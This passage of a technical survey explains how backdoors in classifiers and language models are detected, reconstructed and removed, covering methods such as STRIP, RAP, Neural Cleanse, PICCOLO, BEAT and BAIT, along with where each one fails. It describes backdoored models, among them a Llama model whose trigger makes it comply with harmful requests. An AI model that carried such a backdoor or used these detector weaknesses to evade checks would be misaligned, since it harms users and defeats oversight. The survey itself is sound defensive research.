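2. The defender picks a rare word r and retrains only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. The rest of the model stays the same.
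3. The training uses clean inputs that have the protected label. If p(x) is the probability of that label for input x, adding r lowers it by

$$
\Delta(x) = p(x) - p(r + x)
$$

4. Training minimizes the average over these inputs of

$$
\max(0,\; 0.1 - \Delta(x)) + \max(0,\; \Delta(x) - 0.3)
$$

5. The defender measures Δ on clean inputs and sets the threshold so that only 1% of them fall below it.
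6. At run time, whenever the model gives an input the protected label, the screen adds r and runs the model again. It flags the input if the drop is below the threshold.

The expression in step 4 is zero when the drop is between 0.1 and 0.3. The upper limit prevents r from becoming so strong that it also affects triggered inputs. In a hypothetical example, adding r lowers the probability for a clean review from 0.96 to 0.79 and for a triggered one from 0.99 to 0.98. The drops are 0.17 and 0.01, so a threshold of 0.08 would separate the two reviews.

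RAP needs two model calls per input. In Yang and colleagues' tests, STRIP needed 21, and ONION, which deletes each word in turn, needed over 200 perplexity calculations for a typical long movie review. But RAP retrains an embedding, which requires access to the model's weights, while STRIP also works through an online interface that returns probabilities.

### ONION, STRIP and RAP compared

Yang and colleagues tested all three defenses on BERT classifiers for five datasets. The attacker's label was "positive" for the reviews in IMDB, Yelp and Amazon, and "inoffensive" for the online comments, some of them toxic, in Twitter and Jigsaw. Each triggered input contained one rare word or one ordinary sentence. In a variant of the rare-word attack, the attacker changed only the trigger word's embedding.

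The table gives each defense's false acceptance rate when it is tuned to reject about 1% of clean inputs. Because ONION edits inputs instead of rejecting them, Yang and colleagues counted a triggered input as accepted if the model still gave the edited text the attacker's label.

| Trigger | Dataset | Average words per text | ONION | STRIP | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | IMDB | 229 | 99.2% | 27.8% | 1.4% |
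| Fixed sentence | Yelp | 135 | 99.5% | 31.0% | 0.1% |
| Fixed sentence | Amazon | 78 | 100% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Fixed sentence | Twitter | 17 | 93.6% | 29.9% | 0.03% |
| Fixed sentence | Jigsaw | 64 | 98.7% | 82.8% | 0.1% |
| Rare word | IMDB | 229 | 7.7% | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Rare word | Yelp | 135 | 3.5% | 31.4% | 0% |
| Rare word | Amazon | 78 | 4.8% | 5.1% | 0.01% |
| Rare word | Twitter | 17 | 52.2% | 10.7% | 0% |
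| Rare word | Jigsaw | 64 | 27.7% | 72.8% | 0% |
| Rare word (embedding only) | IMDB | 229 | 6.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Rare word (embedding only) | Yelp | 135 | 3.6% | 48.0% | 0.02% |
| Rare word (embedding only) | Amazon | 78 | 5.4% | 23.0% | 0.1% |
| Rare word (embedding only) | Twitter | 17 | 55.9% | 87.9% | 0.2% |
| Rare word (embedding only) | Jigsaw | 64 | 27.2% | 68.8% | 9.7% |

ONION missed nearly every sentence trigger but worked well against rare-word triggers in reviews. It worked less well on toxic comments because insults are often rare words too. When ONION deletes the insult along with the trigger, the remaining text is inoffensive, so the model gives it the label the attacker wanted.

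STRIP's results were erratic, mostly because its changes to the input could remove the trigger. If the text has only one trigger word, a copy without that word looks like a copy of a clean input. Yang and colleagues used the best replacement rate for each dataset and attack, from 5% to 70%. This favored STRIP because a real defender doesn't know the attack.

Trigger sentences are similarly fragile. The IMDB trigger had 14 words, so at that dataset's best rate of 5%, it survived intact in about half of the copies. On Jigsaw, the best rate was 60%, at which a ten-word sentence would almost never survive intact.

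RAP was by far the best of the three, though it did notably worse on Jigsaw. It also remained effective after Yang and colleagues trained the backdoored models further on clean data, missing between 0% and 8.9% of triggered inputs. However, these results come from RAP's own designers, and every trigger they tested had a fixed wording. RAP also assumes that clean predictions are easier to disturb than triggered ones, so it could not tell the two apart in a model that was equally stable on both.

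ONION's failure on sentences contrasts with its original tests, in which Qi and colleagues used it to lower the success of a fixed-sentence attack from 100% to 62%. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. Qi and colleagues used one-line movie reviews, while the IMDB reviews run to hundreds of words. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) attributes ONION's failure on IMDB to this length, which dilutes the effect of any single word. The trigger sentence matters too, since deleting a word from "I watched this 3D movie" probably damages the trigger more than deleting one from a 14-word sentence.

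The threshold also affects the results. When Yang and colleagues allowed 5% false rejection, ONION's false acceptance rate for sentences fell to 79% on IMDB, 66% on Yelp and 77% on Amazon. But the same change raised false acceptance for rare words on IMDB from 7.7% to 10.1%, apparently because ONION had started to delete the words that expressed the reviewer's opinion. The Twitter result is harder to explain, since tweets are short and ONION still let through 94% of the sentences. Deleted insults may be part of the reason.

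### Triggers that need the right input

The principle behind STRIP and RAP fails if the trigger works only in combination with something else in the input. Gao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR10 with a trigger meant to work on seven of the ten classes, including airplanes, cats and frogs. It made the model answer "horse" for 98.2% of images from those classes, but for only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks.

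Blending an image of a cat carrying the trigger with an image of a truck preserves the trigger but may make the cat unrecognizable, and this backdoor needs both the trigger and the cat. If the cat is unrecognizable, the model's predictions become uncertain, as they would for a clean image. The entropies of triggered and clean images still had visibly different distributions, so a defender with some triggered examples could have used the difference. STRIP is intended for defenders who have no such examples, and Gao and colleagues concede that it is not effective against this kind of trigger. Gao, Kim and colleagues likewise left this kind of trigger as an open challenge for text and audio.

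The experiment was also fairly mild, because most classes could activate the backdoor and many blends therefore still contained a suitable image. A narrower condition would probably be harder to detect. The same problem arises in text when a backdoor requires several conditions at once, such as a certain word and a certain topic. It also affects style triggers, because replacing most of the words in a mock-archaic sentence destroys the style.

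One response is to change the model instead of the input. Zhou and colleagues describe BDMMT, which tests inputs on slightly altered versions of the model and has worked against style triggers as well as word and sentence triggers. How the input is changed also matters for less obvious triggers. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that responds to the length of the input, which changes little when words are replaced but more when text is added.

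### Models that write text

STRIP and RAP measure the probabilities of a few fixed labels. A chat model has no fixed labels, and two of its answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing. *ConfGuard* (2025) gives this huge output space as one reason why defenses for classifiers transfer poorly to generative models. Running time is another reason, since 20 extra runs take far longer on a large language model than on a small classifier.

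Yi and colleagues tried a STRIP-style test on a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests when a one-word trigger was present. They added an unrelated question about learning to fly a kite to each prompt and measured how much this changed the probabilities for the first word of the answer. The changes for triggered and clean prompts overlapped heavily. The test used only one added question and one model, but its failure makes sense because the backdoor makes the model follow whatever request it gets, so changing the prompt changes the answer even with the trigger present.

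They also tested two existing methods that compare whole answers. One deletes each word of the prompt in turn and checks whether any deletion sharply changes the answer's meaning, as removing the trigger should. The other paraphrases the prompt by translating it into another language and back. On three chat models with three triggers each, with 5% of clean prompts wrongly rejected, deletion caught between 0% and 91% of triggered prompts and paraphrasing caught between 0% and 99%. Deletion works poorly when the trigger has several words, and paraphrasing fails when the trigger survives translation.

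Yi and colleagues' own method, BEAT, keeps the suspicious prompt whole and tests whether its effect spreads to another request:

1. The defender picks a harmful request that the model refuses consistently, called the probe, and collects the beginnings of ten answers to it.
2. When a prompt arrives, BEAT attaches it to the probe and collects ten more beginnings.
3. BEAT converts both sets into numerical representations of their meaning and computes the distance between the sets.
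4. It flags the prompt if the distance is above a threshold.

The model keeps refusing the probe when it is paired with an ordinary prompt, but starts complying when the prompt contains the trigger. BEAT relies on the same input-agnostic behavior as STRIP, but doesn't need to damage the text around the trigger. At a 5% false rejection rate, it caught every triggered prompt in tests on those three models and on five backdoors from a public competition.

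BEAT did somewhat worse when the trigger was a sentence structure. BEAT attaches the prompt to another request, which can disrupt that structure. On these triggers, Yi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 93.7% for BEAT, compared with 65.5% for paraphrasing and 44.6% for deletion. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered input gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing would give 50%.

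BEAT also assumes that a broken refusal shows in the first ten words of the answer. In a test where this did not hold, its AUROC fell to 47%, though reading 50 words restored it to 96%. A more important limit is that BEAT is built for backdoors that make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. A backdoor that inserts security holes into code may have no effect on refusals.

*SpecGuard* describes a newer screen that leaves the input unchanged. To speed up generation, many services let a small draft model propose tokens, which the main model accepts or rejects. Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026) found that a clean draft model predicts the main model's answer much less well once a backdoor activates, so the share of accepted tokens drops. Counting accepted tokens requires no additional model calls. With the threshold for this share set to catch 95% of triggered inputs, SpecGuard wrongly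 flagged between 3.3% and 9.7% of clean ones, depending on the backdoor.

### How many alarms would be real?

Rare triggers mean few real alarms, as with the invented screen that raised nearly 600 alarms for each real one. A formula gives the share for any screen. If π is the share of inputs that contain a trigger, FAR the false acceptance rate and FRR the false rejection rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

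$$
\frac{\pi\,(1-\mathrm{FAR})}{\pi\,(1-\mathrm{FAR}) + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FRR}}
$$

Suppose that a service handles a million inputs and ten of them contain the trigger:

| Screen | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every trigger, 1% false rejection | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| STRIP's result for sentences on IMDB, 1% false rejection | 7.2 | 10,000 | 0.07% |
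| SpecGuard's best case, 3.3% false rejection | 9.5 | 33,000 | 0.03% |
| SpecGuard's worst case, 9.7% false rejection | 9.5 | 97,000 | 0.01% |
| Catches every trigger, 0.001% false rejection | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Catching more triggers barely changes the share of alarms that are real, because almost all alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be real, the defender would need a false rejection rate of 0.001% instead of 1%.

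None of these experiments was large enough to establish such a rate. STRIP separated 2,000 clean CIFAR10 images perfectly from the triggered ones, but a screen that wrongly rejects 0.15% of clean inputs would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 2,000 images. At that rate, a million clean inputs would produce about 1,500 false alarms. Showing with similar confidence that the rate is below 0.001% would take about 300,000 clean inputs with no false alarms.

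How much the false alarms matter depends on what the service does with flagged inputs. Wen, Salem and colleagues suggest sending them to a safer fallback, such as a different model. At a 1% false rejection rate, the fallback would handle about one request in a hundred, and most users would notice little difference if it was reasonably capable. This would block the attacks without the service having to find out which alarms were real.

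## How is a hidden trigger reconstructed from a classifier?

Unlike a run-time screen, a scanner never receives the trigger, so it has to search for it using only the model and some clean inputs. The search is manageable for a classifier because the attacker's target must be one of a fixed list of labels. For each label, the scanner can look for a change that makes the model give that label to every input.

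*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a scanner for image classifiers, and many later methods build on it or use it as a baseline.

### The smallest change that leads to a label

Suppose a model recognizes traffic signs. If the model is clean, someone would have to change a large part of most images to make it label every image a stop sign, because speed limits, warnings and arrows all look different. If it has a backdoor whose target is "stop sign", adding a small sticker to each image is enough.

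Let δₖ be the size of the smallest change that makes the model give label k to all inputs, and let |T| be the size of a trigger whose target is label t. Then

$$
\delta_t \le |T| \ll \min_{k \neq t} \delta_k
$$

The first inequality holds because adding the trigger makes the classifier label every input as t, so the smallest change that does this can't be larger than the trigger. The second is an assumption that holds only if the attacker kept the trigger small and made it work on inputs of every class.

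Neural Cleanse describes a trigger with two arrays. The pattern Δ contains colors, and the mask m determines how strongly the pattern replaces the image at each pixel. For the pixel in row i and column j, and color channel c, the altered image is

$$
x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\, x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\, \Delta_{i,j,c}
$$

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern, and values in between blend the two. At 0.5, a pixel of brightness 100 and a pattern of brightness 200 give 150. Triggers in the attacks known at the time used only 0 and 1, but allowing values in between lets the scanner use gradient descent, which calculates how a slight change to each number would affect the result, then adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that improves it.

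For each label y_t, the scanner looks for the mask and pattern that minimize, over a set of clean images X,

$$
\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X
$$

Here A(x, m, Δ) is the altered image and f is the model. The loss ℓ is small when the model confidently gives the label y_t. The second term penalizes the mask's size |m|, which is the sum of its values, or roughly the number of pixels changed. Without this penalty, the search could cover every image with a stop sign. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images still get the label.

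The search has to run once per label, so it is slow for models with many labels. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, it took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Stopping most of the searches early and finishing only the promising ones reduced this to 1.3 hours. A later method, K-Arm, repeatedly shifts computation to labels whose triggers are small or shrinking fast. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that K-Arm cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with methods that search every label in full.

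### Finding the odd label out

The search always produces a trigger for every label, even in a clean model. The scanner therefore has to decide whether one of them is abnormally small. If sₖ is the size of the trigger for label k and s̃ is the median size, Neural Cleanse computes an anomaly index:

$$
\text{index}_k = \frac{|s_k - \tilde{s}|}{1.4826 \times \text{median}_j\, |s_j - \tilde{s}|}
$$

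The median in the denominator is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the trigger sizes from their own median. Unlike a standard deviation, it barely changes when a few sizes are extreme. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

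The published code comes with a sample run on a backdoored traffic-sign model with 43 labels. The median trigger size is 64.47 and the deviation, with the factor already included, is 13.24. The smallest trigger belongs to label 33 and has a size of 16.12, so its index is

$$
\frac{64.47 - 16.12}{13.24} = 3.65
$$

This is well above the threshold of 2. Any trigger smaller than about 38 would have crossed it, but only label 33's did.

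### How close the reconstructions came

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. They created four of the backdoors by poisoning the training data with images that had a white square in the corner. The other two came from an earlier study, whose attack designs the trigger to strongly activate particular neurons in the network. The index was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for all the clean ones.

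The scanner flagged the backdoor's target label every time, but it also wrongly flagged 23 labels in the model with 1,283 labels and one in another face-recognition model. The table compares the sizes of the real and reconstructed triggers, measured as the sum of the mask values.

| Model | Real trigger | Size | Reconstructed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | White square | 16 | 12.0 |
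| Traffic signs | White square | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces (1,283 people) | White square | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces (65 people) | White square | 576 | 171 |
| Faces (2,622 people) | Square designed around neurons | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces (2,622 people) | Watermark designed around neurons | 3,598 | 574 |

All the reconstructed triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images. The first four appeared in the same corner as the originals, with some pixels missing or the wrong color. The last two were in the wrong place, looked different and were much smaller than the originals. One reason for the differences is that the penalty removes pixels the backdoor doesn't need. Another is that the model may not have learned the exact trigger, so a slightly different pattern can work even better. *UNICORN* (2023), which also handles triggers other than patches, also found that a similar but not identical trigger can activate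 a backdoor. A successful scan therefore gives a defender a pattern that activates the backdoor, but not necessarily the trigger the attacker plans to use.

Larger triggers are harder to detect because they are closer in size to the triggers reconstructed for clean labels. On the traffic signs, the test stopped working once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. It also failed when more than eight of the 43 labels had their own backdoors, because a small trigger was then no longer an outlier, though the search still reconstructed all of those triggers. A trigger that works only on certain classes is a more basic problem, as it was for STRIP, because no small change then sends every input to the target label.

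### Unstable results and false triggers

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, proved that Neural Cleanse's outlier test can't work on a classifier with two labels. The median of two trigger sizes lies halfway between them, so each size's distance from the median equals the median absolute deviation. The anomaly index is therefore always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, whatever the sizes are. Neural Cleanse would pass every such model as clean, including any that sorts reviews into positive and negative.

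Qiu and colleagues also trained clean and backdoored versions of four large networks on two image datasets. The trigger was a small patch, a kind that Neural Cleanse should find. It classified both models correctly in only one of the eight pairs. It flagged both models in two pairs and neither model in the other five. The difference between clean and backdoored models tended to shrink as the networks got deeper. The test was small, with one pair for each combination of network and dataset, and the developers of Neural Cleanse have warned that incorrect settings can badly hurt its performance. But a defender who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor has no easy way to tell that the settings are wrong. Qiu and colleagues still considered Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three scanners they examined.

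Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, found that a likely cause of some of these failures is that the search often settles on a pattern that works well but is unrelated to the backdoor. In one model trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include "airplane", Neural Cleanse produced a trigger that nobody had planted. It resembled an airplane, so the model classified it as one.

Such false triggers make clean labels look backdoored and hide the real trigger among other small ones. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports that existing scanners could wrongly flag hundreds of clean models in TrojAI, a program of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Research teams in TrojAI received large collections of models, about half of them backdoored, and had to identify the backdoored ones.

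Their remedy, Ex-Ray, checks whether a reconstructed trigger merely imitates the target class:

1. Given images of two classes, Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations distinguish them. Swapping these activations between the classes also swaps the model's answers.
2. It finds the corresponding set for images of the first class with and without the reconstructed trigger.
3. If the two sets overlap substantially, it dismisses the trigger as natural.

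Reese and colleagues illustrate this with two people, Alex and Brian, who differ only in their noses. If a supposed trigger makes the classifier label Alex as Brian by changing the features that represent the nose, it is probably Brian's nose rather than a backdoor trigger. In TrojAI's second to fourth rounds, Ex-Ray removed 78–100% of the false alarms but increased missed backdoors by up to 30%.

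A natural trigger can be harmful even though nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues point out that models learn shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker can exploit these much like a planted trigger. A scanner that flags such a shortcut has raised a false alarm if the defender is looking only for sabotage, but it may have correctly identified a weakness in the model.

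*BEAGLE* (2023) found that inversion methods that work on one attack may fail on another, so a defender who doesn't know the attack can't be sure which method to use. One of its test cases was an attack that slightly warps the whole image, in a way people hardly notice, and a search for a small patch is poorly suited to finding such a trigger.

### Why words are harder than pixels

Gradient descent suits images because a slightly brighter pixel still gives a valid image. Words are discrete, so text can't be changed gradually in the same way, for example from "cf" to "movie".

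A language model first looks up each token's embedding in a table. Gradients can be used to improve an embedding, but they can't pass through the lookup to choose a different token. BERT's table contains only about 30,000 embeddings, each made up of 768 numbers, so a search that moves freely between them usually ends at a point that matches no token.

*PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen et al., 2022) gives an example from a TrojAI sentiment model whose trigger was "immensity". A search that wasn't limited to real words found an embedding that changed the model's answer on all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", worked on only 25% of them.

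Searching over mixtures of tokens instead of free embeddings doesn't always recover the trigger. BERT splits the trigger word "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity". An existing method that optimized three tokens independently found "im", "van" and "duty", which worked on about 70% of the sentences. Each token seemed useful on its own, but the search didn't require them to form a word.

The defender doesn't know the trigger's length either. An image scanner can start with a large patch and gradually shrink it, but a text search can't remove a word gradually. Allowing many words produces false triggers, because a long enough string of negative words will make even a clean model call a review negative.

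### PICCOLO: looking for part of the trigger

PICCOLO searches for whole words and doesn't try to recover the complete trigger. The defender needs the model and up to 20 clean sentences per label. For each possible target label, the method works as follows:

1. It represents an unknown word as a list of about 7,000 weights, one for each common word in its dictionary. A fixed table converts these into weights on tokens and then into embeddings. This replaces the lookup with multiplication, so gradients can reach the word weights. It also makes "im", "men" and "sity" rise and fall together.
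2. It inserts two unknown words into the clean sentences and adjusts their weights until the model tends to give the target label.
3. It takes the highest-weighted words, 10 or 20 from each list depending on the model, and tests them singly and in pairs. If any combination succeeds on more than 90% of the sentences, PICCOLO declares the model backdoored.
4. Otherwise, it checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the presence of any of these words.

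The last step is for long triggers, where one or two words may not be enough to activate the backdoor. Many text classifiers summarize the input in a single list of numbers and compute the label from that summary. PICCOLO trains a simple linear classifier to tell from the summary whether a word w is present. The weights of this classifier, θ_w, show where the model stores that information. PICCOLO then varies each number in the summary to measure how much it affects the target label, which gives a second list, I. The score is their dot product:

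$$
d_w = \theta_w \cdot I
$$

A high score means the model's decision relies on the same numbers that reveal the word. PICCOLO flags the model if the score is above 170, a threshold Liu and colleagues chose from experience with clean and backdoored models.

In one TrojAI model, the trigger was "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair from it worked reliably, so testing combinations alone would have missed the backdoor. PICCOLO found "belief", which scored 193, while the most suspicious word in a clean comparison model scored 119.

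Liu and colleagues tested PICCOLO on models from TrojAI's fifth to seventh rounds. In the sixth round's test set, it detected 213 of 240 backdoored sentiment classifiers (89%) and wrongly flagged 18 of 240 clean ones. On the half of these models built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, its accuracy was 92%, compared with 65% for the method that produced "im", "van" and "duty". PICCOLO's overall accuracy in that round fell from about 91% to 82% without whole-word search, and to 77% without the sensitivity check.

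When the triggers used words from outside the dictionary, the detection rate fell to 53–58%. Larger dictionaries that contained the trigger words raised it to 83–87% but needed more memory.

### Dynamic bound-scaling: narrowing the search gradually

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) addressed the same problem at the level of tokens in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*. Their method also starts from a mixture but gradually forces it to become a single real token.

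Each position i in the unknown trigger has a score w_ij for every token j in the vocabulary. The method converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$
\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(w_{ij}/\lambda)}{\sum_{k}\exp(w_{ik}/\lambda)}
$$

The model receives the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by α. The number λ is called the temperature (it is unrelated to the λ in Neural Cleanse) and controls how evenly the weight is spread. With three tokens and invented scores, it has this effect:

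| Token | Score | Weight at λ = 2 | Weight at λ = 1 | Weight at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cf | 2 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.993 |
| movie | 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.007 |
| great | 0 | 0.19 | 0.09 | under 0.001 |

At a high temperature the search is easy, but it tends to end in a meaningless blend of tokens. At a low temperature the result is nearly a real token, but small changes in the scores can have abrupt effects, and the search gets stuck on tokens that don't activate the backdoor. Shen and colleagues therefore change the temperature during the search:

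1. For one possible target label, the method begins at a high temperature and adjusts the scores to make the model give that label to 20 clean inputs.
2. It checks the loss at regular intervals. If the loss is small, it halves the temperature.
3. If the loss is too large, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores so that the search restarts from somewhere else.
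4. It records a trigger only when every position has become a single token and the loss is still small.
5. After trying all the labels, it flags the model if the lowest loss is below a threshold.

A real trigger works almost every time, so its loss must be very small. If the search reaches a real token with a large loss, the defender knows it has gone wrong and can return to a higher temperature. The final test compares the loss with a threshold learned from other models rather than with the losses for the same model's other labels. It therefore avoids the flaw that Qiu and colleagues found in Neural Cleanse and also works with only two labels. However, the defender needs a collection of similar models known to be clean or backdoored.

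The table shows both methods' accuracy on the TrojAI test sets, where about half of the models have backdoors, so guessing would score about 50%.

| TrojAI round | Task | PICCOLO | Dynamic bound-scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Judging sentiment | 87.2% | Not reported |
| 6 | Judging sentiment | 90.6% | 95.4% |
| 7 | Recognizing names of people and places | 89.8% | 91.6% |
| 8 | Answering questions from a text | Not tested | 90.5% |

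Dynamic bound-scaling did better than PICCOLO in both rounds they share, and took three to ten minutes per model. Some of the same people designed both methods, so neither column is an independent evaluation. However, PICCOLO also ranked first in rounds 6 and 7 on TrojAI's public leaderboard, which scored entries on models that the teams could not see. In round 5 it ranked behind scanners that had learned from the training models. Liu and colleagues attribute this to triggers that appeared in both the training and test sets, which gave those scanners an advantage they would not have against a new attacker.

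Shen and colleagues also tested a backdoor that works only when every word of its trigger is present. The search then has few partial successes to guide it, and accuracy fell to 87.5% on 40 models. A real defender would probably be less accurate, because the tests used a different threshold for this attack than for two others, and the defender would not know which to choose.

An accuracy of about 90% is less reassuring outside a competition. If a company scanned 1,000 sentiment models, 10 of which had backdoors, PICCOLO at its round 6 rates would catch about nine of them and also flag 74 clean ones. Someone could examine those 83 models by hand, which is far more manageable than checking a large number of run-time alarms. But the reconstructed words may not show which models have backdoors, because a clean model can have natural triggers too.

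Both methods need the backdoor to have some recurring words, and both use the classifier's short list of labels, which a model that writes free text doesn't have.

### What to do with a reconstructed trigger

The simplest response is to reject the model. This requires only a correct verdict, so a partial reconstruction such as "belief" is enough. Wang and colleagues note that rejection isn't always practical, for example if the customer has an unusual task or lacks the data to train a replacement. They therefore tested three ways of using the reconstructed trigger to keep the model in service.

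A reconstructed trigger can be used to filter inputs at run time. Wang and colleagues identified the neurons that respond most strongly to the reconstructed trigger, then flagged inputs that activated them unusually strongly. At a false rejection rate of 5%, the filter missed fewer than 2% of triggered images for the four models whose trigger was a white square. For the two triggers designed to activate particular neurons, it missed 4.3% and 28.5%. The reconstructions of those two triggers activated the relevant neurons only about half as strongly as the real ones.

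Another option is to disable the neurons that respond to the reconstructed trigger. This worked on the white squares but failed on one of the other triggers. After Wang and colleagues disabled 30% of the neurons in one layer, the reconstructed trigger succeeded only 10.1% of the time, but the real one still succeeded 87.3%. A defender who tested the repair with the reconstructed trigger would have thought the model was nearly safe.

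Retraining the model worked best. Wang and colleagues took a sample of clean images, usually a tenth of the training data, and added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of them, keeping the correct labels. One pass through this data trained the model to ignore the trigger. For comparison, they also retrained on clean images alone. The table shows how often the real trigger still succeeded.

| Model | Before | Retrained with reconstructed trigger | Retrained on clean images only |
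|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9% | 0.6% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 0.1% | 95.7% |
| Faces (1,283 people) | 97.2% | 6.7% | 95.1% |
| Faces (65 people) | 97.0% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| Faces, square designed around neurons | 99.9% | 3.7% | 10.9% |
| Faces, watermark designed around neurons | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |

For the four white squares, the defense depended on the reconstructed trigger. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.6 points. Retraining against triggers reconstructed for labels that had no backdoor lowered accuracy by less than one point, so false alarms do little harm if the defender responds by retraining. When a traffic-sign model had nine triggers for the same label, each scan found only one, but three rounds of scanning and retraining reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%.

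The approach also works on text. When Shen and colleagues used their reconstructed triggers to retrain 60 TrojAI models, average attack success fell from 98% to about 6%, and clean accuracy fell by no more than 2 points on any task.

Lukas and Kerschbaum got much worse results when they repaired image models with Neural Cleanse. Their defender had 1–5% of the training data and could lose at most 2 points of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a simple patch still succeeded 10–13% of the time after the repair, and a trigger blended into the whole image succeeded 72–84% of the time. Ordinary retraining with a penalty on large weights worked as well or better in nearly every case on that dataset, without any reconstructed trigger. They attribute the poor results to reconstructions that were too unlike the real triggers. In larger models, they found that inversion could often detect a backdoor without recovering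 a trigger accurate enough to remove it.

Reese and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after the full TrojAI program. They write that trigger inversion was arguably the program's most successful detection approach, especially on the larger models of the later rounds, but they consider complete backdoor removal unsolved. A defender who retrains a model can measure its response to the triggers already found but has no comparable test for any that remain.

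## How is trigger reconstruction extended to models that generate text?

A scanner can try each of a classifier's labels as the backdoor's target, but in a model that generates text, the target could be any text, from a single command to a paragraph of propaganda. The defender therefore has to search for both the trigger and the target text, each a sequence of tokens from a large vocabulary.

Some recent open models have vocabularies of about 150,000 tokens. The number of possible three-token triggers is then

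$$
150{,}000^3 = 3.375 \times 10^{15}
$$

or more than three quadrillion. Testing a million of them per second would take about 107 years. If the target is also three tokens long, there are about 10³¹ combinations of trigger and target.

One way to search for the trigger and its target output together is to look for a trigger that makes the model give the same answer to unrelated prompts, whatever that answer is. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, built a search that does this one token at a time. It adjusts the trigger until the answers agree on their first token, records that token as part of the target, and moves on to the next. The search was unstable because the trigger had to keep producing all the recorded tokens while it changed to produce a new one. In one Llama-2 model, the real trigger and target had a loss of 0.1, but four versions of the search still had losses of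 about 4.5 after 1,000 steps.

Across 122 models, five versions averaged an AUROC of about 61%, not much better than guessing. One of them used dynamic bound-scaling, which had worked well on classifiers. Later methods mostly avoid the double search by looking for only the target or only the trigger.

### BAIT: reconstructing the target instead

BAIT searches only for the target text, relying on a side effect of training. A language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, including the earlier tokens of the answer. If the target is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", the model learns to produce "We" after the trigger, and also to produce "kidnapped" after "We have". It can make the second prediction even when the trigger is absent.

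Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for the strength of this link. Let Q(t) be the average probability that the model produces the target's t-th token after the preceding ones, whether or not the prompt contains the trigger. For every token after the first,

$$
Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}
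$$

Here ε is the fraction of training examples that are poisoned, m is the number of tokens in the target, and |V| is the vocabulary size. The model outputs the full target with average probability α on poisoned examples and the full normal answer with average probability β on clean ones.

In one Llama-3 model, ε was 0.01, α was 0.8, β was 0.15 and m was 10. For the last token, the numerator is 0.0064 and the denominator about 0.0082, so the bound is 0.78. The second term in the denominator, which represents clean text that happens to match the target, adds only about 0.000001.

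That term is so small because the derivation assumes that the target appears only in poisoned data and that the model spreads its other predictions evenly over the vocabulary. But many ordinary answers also start with "We". In the model with the kidnapping target, the average probability of "have" after "We" was only 0.68.

The link between tokens reduces the search to the target's first token. BAIT needs 20 clean prompts and works as follows:

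1. It takes one token from the vocabulary and adds it to the end of every prompt, as if the model had already begun its answer with it.
2. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts and computes the entropy of the result.
3. If the entropy is below 0.5, BAIT accepts the most probable token. If it is above 1, the prompts lead to different answers, and BAIT moves on to another first token.
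4. In between, BAIT takes the five most probable tokens, looks one step further ahead, and chooses the one that leads to the most predictable next token.
5. It continues until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens, then computes a Q-score, the average probability of all the tokens after the first:

$$
\text{Q-score} = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t=2}^{m} Q(t)
$$

6. After trying every first token, it flags the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

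Looking ahead matters because averaging over 20 prompts gives only a rough estimate of each token's probability. With one set of 20 prompts for the kidnapping target, the average probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always took the most probable token produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of 0.37, and missed the backdoor. BAIT also checked the token after each candidate. The best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99.

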